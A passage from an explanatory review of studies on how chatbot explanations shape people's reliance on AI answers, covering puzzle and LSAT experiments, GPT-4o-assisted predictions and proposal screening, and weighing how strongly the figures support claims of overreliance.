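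In three studies, Cohen, Feng and Bloch compared chatbot explanations with other forms of help on visual puzzles and LSAT problems, and found that the kind of problem mattered. On the puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but didn't improve their accuracy more than the AI's answer alone did. They also made people much less likely to recover from the AI's errors. The researchers call this combination the "Persuasion Paradox".

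For LSAT problems, chatbot explanations produced the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, even compared with explanations written by experts. This may be partly because people can check a written argument against the words of a logic problem. In a visual puzzle, they first have to match the explanation to the shapes, which could make a false statement harder to spot. This doesn't fully explain why summaries didn't help in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, which also used LSAT-style problems. Those summaries may have left out steps that people needed to check.

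### Accepting an answer without feeling that one understands it

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers, but their figures only partly support this. The after-the-fact argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones.

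Giving arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% and raised acceptance of right ones. This group judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% in the group that saw no explanation, but the group that saw the full trace also reached 60.4%. With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, the drop of about seven points is only about seven judgements. The evidence for two-sided explanations is therefore promising but weak.

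Marusich and colleagues found less benefit in a larger study. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income, with the help of GPT-4o's predictions. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The three kinds of explanation had similar average lengths, so length alone is unlikely to explain differences in their effects.

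The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. People learned the correct answer after every case, so they had far more chance to notice the AI's mistakes than most chatbot users do. That feedback may also have taught them when to ignore a persuasive explanation, in which case explanations would make people follow the AI even more often in ordinary use.

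The effect can also appear when experienced people make realistic decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators screened proposals for a social-impact competition. AI recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve the results.

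Evaluators became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject a proposal, including some proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. According to Wright, the researchers found fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice, and linked the problem to the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion could have had this effect if evaluators stopped checking recommendations they thought they understood. But evaluators who knew they didn't understand a recommendation might also have followed it, because rejecting a proposal is easier to defend when the AI has already supplied the reasons.
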